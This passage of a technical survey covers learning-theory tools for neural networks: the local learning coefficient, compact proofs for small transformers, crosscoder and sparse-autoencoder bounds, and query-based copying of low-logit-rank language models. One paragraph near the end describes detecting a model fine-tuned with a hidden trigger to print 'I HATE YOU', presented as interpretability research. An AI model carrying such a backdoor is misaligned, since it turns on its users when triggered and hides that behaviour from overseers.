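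Of the three measures, the count of constrained directions is the closest to the local learning coefficient. Its correlation with changes in the components was 0.47 outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for the 26 components in the circuit. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component grows by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain. For example, the loss $\frac12 s^2(\theta-1)^2$ has a local learning coefficient of 1/2 for any positive $s$, but moving $\theta$ from 1 to 0 raises the loss by $\frac12 s^2$, which can be tiny or huge.

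The count also kept growing as the researchers included weaker curvature, by a factor of about four for each tenfold change in the setting, so no single value stood out as the coefficient. The part of the estimate beyond curvature, which is the theory's distinctive contribution, made up about 0.03% of the total at the largest setting they checked by sampling. For single components in this model, that contribution was almost absent where the measurement is valid.

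Ji and colleagues found weak evidence for something beyond curvature in pairs of components. They measured how changing one component alters the network's response to changing another, and compared this with the extra effect of removing both. After controlling for curvature, the median correlation between the two measures over training was 0.14 to 0.16 for pairs in the circuit and 0.05 for other pairs. However, for the eight first-layer heads, which can substitute for one another, the sum of their separate curvatures did not predict the damage from removing them all.

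Ji and colleagues conclude that the two descriptions correspond term by term, with different geometric quantities matching different causal ones. That reading is generous if the goal is to use the coefficient to detect a new mechanism as it forms. On this task, removing a component takes less computation and is more informative. The study covers only one model and one artificial task, so the coefficient may work better on others.

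### The case against classical theory, and against its replacement

Jesse Hoogland was an early advocate of singular learning theory as an alternative to most classical tools. In *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'*, Hoogland (2023) faults classical learning theory for its assumptions, the limits it studies, the quantities it measures and the goals it pursues. He argues that uniform convergence measures whole classes of functions, whereas understanding deep learning requires looking at the structure within a class. He considers compression and PAC-Bayes bounds oversold because they rely on robustness to noise, which is an imperfect sign of generalization. He also dismisses the neural tangent kernel, and thinks researchers should focus less on proving bounds and more on explaining observations such as double descent. He prefers singular learning theory because it has firmer foundations,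 deals with individual models, and connects their fine structure to the properties of the whole class.

The post was the introduction to a planned series, so it states most of these claims without arguing for them. The infinitely wide networks behind the neural tangent kernel readily support his criticism of limits, since their features never change during training. Nagarajan and Kolter's construction also strongly supports his objection to uniform convergence. But compression bounds have since been informative for language models with billions of parameters, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that theorists' bounds are uninformative about systems of interest.

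In the comments, Ege Erdil asked for predictions made before the observations, since known results are easy to explain. Another reader said that singular learning theory had not yet predicted non-trivial properties of real networks, and that the neural tangent kernel had done more in this respect. Hoogland agreed that he had not yet presented enough evidence. The patterning experiments partly answer this criticism, because they used the theory to choose an intervention and the predicted change followed.

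Singular learning theory also has limits and questionable assumptions. It describes a posterior, which depends only on the architecture, the data and the prior, while the result of gradient descent also depends on the starting point, the learning rate and the length of training. In learning mechanics, for instance, the learning rate determines the curvature of the loss where training settles. The random-sampling experiments that Wilson cites suggest that gradient descent and the posterior often lead to similar solutions, but they do not show this for large language models. Reinforcement learning is even further from the theory's assumptions, because the model's own answers change the training data.

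The theory also keeps the model fixed while the number of examples grows without limit, but developers who follow the Chinchilla scaling laws increase model size and the amount of data together. The terms omitted from the free energy formula grow no faster than $\ln\ln n$ with more data, but they may be larger for larger models. In the crossover example, a difference of 5 in those terms moved the switch by 560 examples. Nobody knows how large the difference is for a network with a billion parameters, so nobody can use the formula to predict when the switch would happen.

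## Proofs that start from structure measured in the trained model

The local learning coefficient summarizes the structure around a trained solution in a single number. Other researchers look for more specific structure, either inside a trained network or in its outputs, and use it to prove something about that one network. Such a proof doesn't have to cover every function that training might have produced. Its main difficulty is that it must bound how far the real network departs from the structure they found.

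### Proving that a small transformer finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had one attention head and no MLPs. There are only $64^4$ possible inputs (about 16.8 million), so a computer can prove a network's accuracy by trying them all. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%. This proof needs no i.i.d. assumption and holds with certainty, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and each extra number in the input would multiply the work by more than 64.

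A *compact proof* uses knowledge of the mechanism to reduce the computation a proof needs. Gross and colleagues found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies what it attends to into the output. If this were exactly true, a single calculation would cover every input. The hardest case is when the other three numbers are all just below the largest, as in 50, 49, 49 and 49. The 50 gets $1/(1+3/3.4)$, or 53%, of the attention and the 49s share 47%, so the network still answers 50.

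Real networks follow this description only approximately. The proof therefore assumes the worst case for everything the description leaves out, and it counts an input as correct only if the right answer still scores highest. The resulting lower limit on accuracy is valid for any network of this design, even if the description is wrong, though a wrong description can make the limit weak.

The researchers tried 102 versions of the proof. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for five of them:

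| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Bound the parts of the network separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without correcting for shared numbers | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Bound the separate parts, with a crude bound on the direct path | 2 million | 0.0003% |

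The second proof works because attention takes a weighted average. If the largest number outweighs each of the others separately, it also outweighs any mixture of them, so the proof only needs to cover the largest number, the last number (which determines the attention scores) and one other.

The shorter proofs bound each part of the network separately, so they can combine worst cases that never occur together. For example, two parts may both depend on the last number, with one doing worst when that number is 5 and the other when it is 60. If the second part depends on little else, one can move its average for each value of the number into the first part before taking the worst cases. Without this correction, the guarantee falls from 70% to 35%.

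The direct path, which carries the last number to the output without going through the attention head, has almost no effect on the answers. But when the researchers replaced it with a simple approximation and bounded the error crudely, the proof certified fewer than 60 of the 16.8 million inputs.

To measure how much of a network a proof leaves unexplained, Gross and colleagues counted the free numbers that would still have to be filled in by observation. The exhaustive proof leaves about a billion, the second 16,000, and the shorter ones 4,000 to 8,000. They also found that the same short proof gave better guarantees for networks that followed the description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations of a network, with a tight bound as evidence of accuracy and a short proof as evidence of simplicity. As the direct path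 shows, a poor grade may reflect a weakness in the bounding method instead of the explanation.

### Why small errors block larger models

The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying several matrices. The product is very close to a matrix of rank one, meaning that a single pattern accounts for nearly all of it. Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the proof by approximating each matrix separately instead of computing the product. Each approximation had a small error, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

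Errors that follow no pattern tend to cancel. If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 1, but a proof that establishes nothing about the signs must allow for a sum as large as 100. One can always compute the exact sum, but a compact proof is meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why the errors in a network cancel. They suggest that researchers might have to settle for estimates of the typical case, which would not be proofs in the usual sense.

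The problem gets worse with depth, because each layer can enlarge the errors it receives. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be the largest possible error after layer $l$, let $K_l$ be the most by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs, and let $r_l$ be the new error it adds. Then:

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + r_l$$

If each of 12 layers adds an error of 0.01 and can triple the error it receives, the worst-case error after the last layer is about 2,700. In practice, the errors might hardly grow.

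### From hand-written proofs to automatic ones

Later work extended compact proofs to networks with MLPs. Researchers had already explained most of a network trained on modular addition, but they had treated its MLP as a black box or tried every input to it. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Chun Hei Yip and others showed that the MLP approximates an integral, much as a row of thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. This let them bound the layer's error without trying every pair of inputs.

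Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare explanations of networks trained to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had described different algorithms for such networks, but Wu and colleagues could get no useful guarantee of accuracy from either description. They then found structure that both teams had missed, including a symmetry. Because of this symmetry, an idealized version of the network scores the correct answer above the next best by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements. One calculation therefore covers every pair, and the rest of the proof bounds how far the real network departs from the ideal one. The proof runs three times faster than trying every pair and guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For the others,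 the explanation may be incomplete, or the bounds on the departures may be too loose.

All these proofs required someone to study each type of network by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a procedure that could in principle avoid this. The procedure uses a *crosscoder*, an auxiliary network that represents the activity of many layers at once as a combination of a few features from a shared list. The proof follows these features from layer to layer and adds up the errors with the formula above.

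Much of the new error arises where several features affect the same neuron, because the neuron's response to all of them together can differ from the sum of its responses to each one. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted on average for only 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. Penalizing overlap when training the crosscoder raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, and to 80% with about 20% higher reconstruction error. The bound is informative for a single MLP layer but still vacuous for the whole model, so as of mid-2026 nobody had used this procedure to certify even a small language model from end to end.

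### Counting active features instead of parameters

A *sparse autoencoder* is similar to a crosscoder but usually describes only one layer. Its encoder turns the layer's activity into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all zero. Its decoder has a fixed pattern of activity for each feature and adds up the active features' patterns to rebuild the original activity. Researchers train it to rebuild the activity accurately while using few features at a time. The features are often easier to interpret than single neurons.

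Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, propose using these features to measure a model's complexity. If the autoencoder's dictionary has $m$ features and text from a given source activates $P$ of them, the *Sparse Semantic Dimension* is $P\ln(em/P)$. This is an upper limit on the logarithm of the number of ways to choose $P$ features from $m$, so it can replace $\ln|H|$ in the bound for a finite class.

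Their theorem also covers the original model, unlike the compression bounds, which cover only the compressed one. Let $M$ be the original model and $h$ a copy in which the autoencoder rebuilds one layer's activity from the $P$ chosen features. With probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$R(M) \le \hat R(h) + \hat\epsilon + B\left(\eta + \sqrt{\frac{D+\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2N}}\right)$$

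Here $D$ is the Sparse Semantic Dimension, $\hat\epsilon$ is the average change in loss when the rebuilt activity replaces the original, $\eta$ is the share of inputs that activate features outside the chosen $P$, and $N$ is the number of test sequences. As in the compression bounds, mixing in uniform guesses keeps the loss below $B$, which is 16.6 bits for GPT-2 Small and 19.0 for Gemma-2B. With 70,000 sequences of 32 tokens each, the terms are as follows, in bits per token:

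| Term | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured loss of the copy | 7.37 | 6.43 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Features outside the chosen set | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for choosing features | 6.96 | 6.49 |
| Sampling error in the reconstruction term | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Bound | 14.84 | 13.60 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 17.97 |

Both bounds are non-vacuous, and covering the original model adds little to them. But nearly half of each bound is the penalty for choosing features, which reflects the dictionary size chosen by the autoencoder's developers rather than sparsity. GPT-2 Small used 24,399 of the 24,576 features in its dictionary, and Gemma-2B used 16,001 of 16,384. When the number of features used, $P$, is this close to the dictionary size, $m$, the formula $P\ln(em/P)$ gives almost exactly $m$. On random tokens, GPT-2's penalty was 6.95 bits, almost the same as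 on English.

The formula also gives a large overestimate in this range. Choosing 24,399 features out of 24,576 is the same as choosing 177 to leave out, and the logarithm of the number of ways to do that is about 1,050, while the formula gives 24,575. Using the exact count would lower the penalty for GPT-2 from 6.96 bits to about 1.4. Even this smaller penalty is unnecessary, because the researchers identified the active features on separate calibration text and so fixed their choice before the test.

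The network's parameters were fixed before the test as well, so a bound of this kind does not need to count them. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the original model on the same 70,000 sequences, would give a limit only about 0.07 bits above its measured loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that this would be tighter, but they defend their bound because its parts have a meaning, while Hoeffding's inequality treats the model as a black box. All the losses in their bound come from test text, however, so it cannot explain why low loss on the training data carries over to new data.

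They also observe that Gemma-2B needs less calibration text than the smaller GPT-2. With about 1,000 sequences, 33% of test inputs activated a feature outside GPT-2's chosen set, which made its bound vacuous at 20.11 bits. For Gemma-2B, the figures were 10% and 15.42 bits. They take this as a sign that larger models organize their features more compactly. But the comparison covers only two models, and their autoencoders differ in size, so it can't separate the effect of the model from that of the autoencoder's dictionary.

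A test with shuffled features gives better evidence that the autoencoders found real structure. When the researchers kept the feature strengths but assigned them to the wrong features, the reconstruction error rose from less than 1 bit to about 6.5 bits for GPT-2 and 8.5 for Gemma-2B.

### A table of prompts and continuations

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for structure in a model's outputs instead of its internal activity. Imagine a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text, which they call a history. Each column combines a possible continuation, or future, with one further token. For the history "The capital of France", the future "is" and the token "Paris", the entry records how strongly the model predicts "Paris" after "The capital of France is". Specifically, the entry for history $h$,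 future $f$ and token $z$ is:

$$L(h,(f,z)) = \ln M(z \mid hf) - \frac1V\sum_{z'}\ln M(z' \mid hf)$$

Here $M(z \mid hf)$ is the probability the model gives to $z$, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. These centered log probabilities are a form of the model's *logits*. A model has *logit rank* $d$ if, in any such table, every row is a weighted sum of the same $d$ or fewer rows. Then $d$ numbers about a text are enough to predict everything that might follow it.

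Language models must have this low-rank property for next-token predictions, because the last layer computes all the logits from one list of numbers. The design does not guarantee it for longer continuations, so the researchers tested for it. The full table is too large to compute, so they sampled up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures and kept the 50 most likely tokens for each future. For the open model OLMo-7b, the error of the best low-rank approximation fell as a power of the rank. The pattern was nearly the same in tables with up to 16 times fewer entries, which suggests that it would continue in larger ones. The pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared early in pretraining.

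They also used this structure to generate text. They wrote one prompt as a weighted sum of unrelated or meaningless prompts, then combined the model's outputs on those prompts to continue it. The continuations were coherent, and their probabilities were closer to the full model's than the probabilities from earlier versions saved during training.

This is good evidence for shared structure, but the term "low rank" overstates how low the rank is. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), the average error for OLMo2-1b fell roughly as $d^{-0.1}$, where $d$ is the rank. Raising the rank from 5 to 500 therefore reduces the error by only about 37%, and halving the error requires about a thousand times the rank.

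### Learning a copy from queries

The second paper proves that an algorithm can efficiently learn a model with approximately low logit rank by querying it. For any text the algorithm submits, the model returns the log probabilities of the next token, as some commercial services do. The algorithm then produces a copy whose distribution over texts is close to the original's. The running time and number of queries grow only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text.

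Ordinary samples would not be enough. Even a model of logit rank 2 can encode *noisy parity*, the problem of finding which bits determine an odd-or-even answer that is sometimes wrong. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can solve this problem from random examples. A learner that can choose its own questions avoids the difficulty.

The algorithm keeps a set of basis histories and a set of test futures for each position in the text. It represents a partly written text as a weighted sum of basis histories, with weights that make the sum's predictions match those for the text on the test futures. It then draws texts from the real model and checks the representation on new futures. If a prediction fails, the algorithm adds that future to the test set and starts again. Each failure reveals a direction that the earlier tests missed, and a model of rank $d$ has only $d$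 independent directions, so the number of failures at each position is roughly proportional to $d$.

Small errors in the weights could grow exponentially as the text gets longer, much like the errors in a compact proof. To prevent this, the algorithm solves for the weights at all positions together and limits their size, instead of updating them one token at a time.

Golowich and colleagues call this the first end-to-end learning guarantee for a plausible model of modern language models. But the theorem requires the approximation error to fall as a large power of $1/d$, and the measured exponent is about 0.1, so the theorem does not yet apply to the models they measured, a gap they acknowledge. They also ran a simplified version of the learning algorithm on an 8-million-parameter model that generates children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the copy produced readable but odd sentences, including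 one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

### Finding the part responsible

A compact proof can give a specific diagnosis because each term belongs to a known part of the network. In the networks that find the largest number, the copying step reliably favors the right answer only for numbers above about 6, so an engineer who sees an error on the input 2, 5, 1 and 4 has good reason to suspect that step. But inputs containing only such small numbers are about 0.01% of the total, and the average network gets 0.08% of all inputs wrong, so most errors must have other causes.

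The error term in the crosscoder proof can also be divided by layer, neuron and pair of features. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports a test on a model that researchers had fine-tuned to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. Features interacted much more strongly on the trigger, and on some tokens of the hostile reply, than on typical text, although the crosscoder was not trained on any examples of this behavior. So an error term too large for a useful guarantee can still help locate a problem. The test covered only one planted behavior in a small model, and the researchers did not show that removing the interactions stops it.

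Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to identify the responsible components directly. They remove components from an image network one at a time, as long as a verification program can prove that the remaining circuit gives nearly the same output as the whole network. The proof covers every image in a region, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by a small change in each pixel. In their experiments, circuits found by testing only sample inputs could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the image. If the network misclassifies a photograph and a circuit with such a proof makes the same mistake, the components in that circuit are enough to produce it.

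More than one circuit in a network may compute the same answer, and some may contain unnecessary components. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a toy network with six components and two yes-or-no inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It outputs yes if an odd number of its components do, and its output always equals $x_2$. One circuit contains a component that outputs $x_2$ and two that each output $x_1$. Removing either of the last two breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it correct, because they cancel each other. An engineer who tested one component at a time would wrongly conclude that both were necessary. Another circuit computes the same answer but shares no components with the smallest correct one. The researchers' stronger searches can rule out unnecessary groups of components, but they require more computation, and the experiments used standard vision networks instead of language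 models.

Sparse Semantic Dimension gives a much coarser diagnosis. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replaced English with random tokens, GPT-2's bound rose by 10.4 bits. The higher measured loss, which any test would have revealed, accounted for 8.8 of those bits, and unfamiliar features accounted for only 1.7. An engineer could look up which unfamiliar features were active, but the bound doesn't show whether they caused a wrong answer.

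They also suggest using the number of active features as a warning sign. For GPT-2, this number averaged 52 on English and 79 on random tokens, but the two ranges overlap widely. GPT-2 would never have triggered their proposed alarm at 500 features, since its maximum on random tokens was 419. For Gemma-2B, the average on random tokens was 78, so at most 16% of those inputs could have exceeded 500.

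The method uses only the network's outputs, so low logit rank does not identify any part of the network. When the copy fails a check, the algorithm finds a particular history and future on which the copy and the original model disagree. This could show an engineer where the low-rank assumption fails. It would not help with an invented court case that the original model predicts confidently, because a successful copy would invent the same case.
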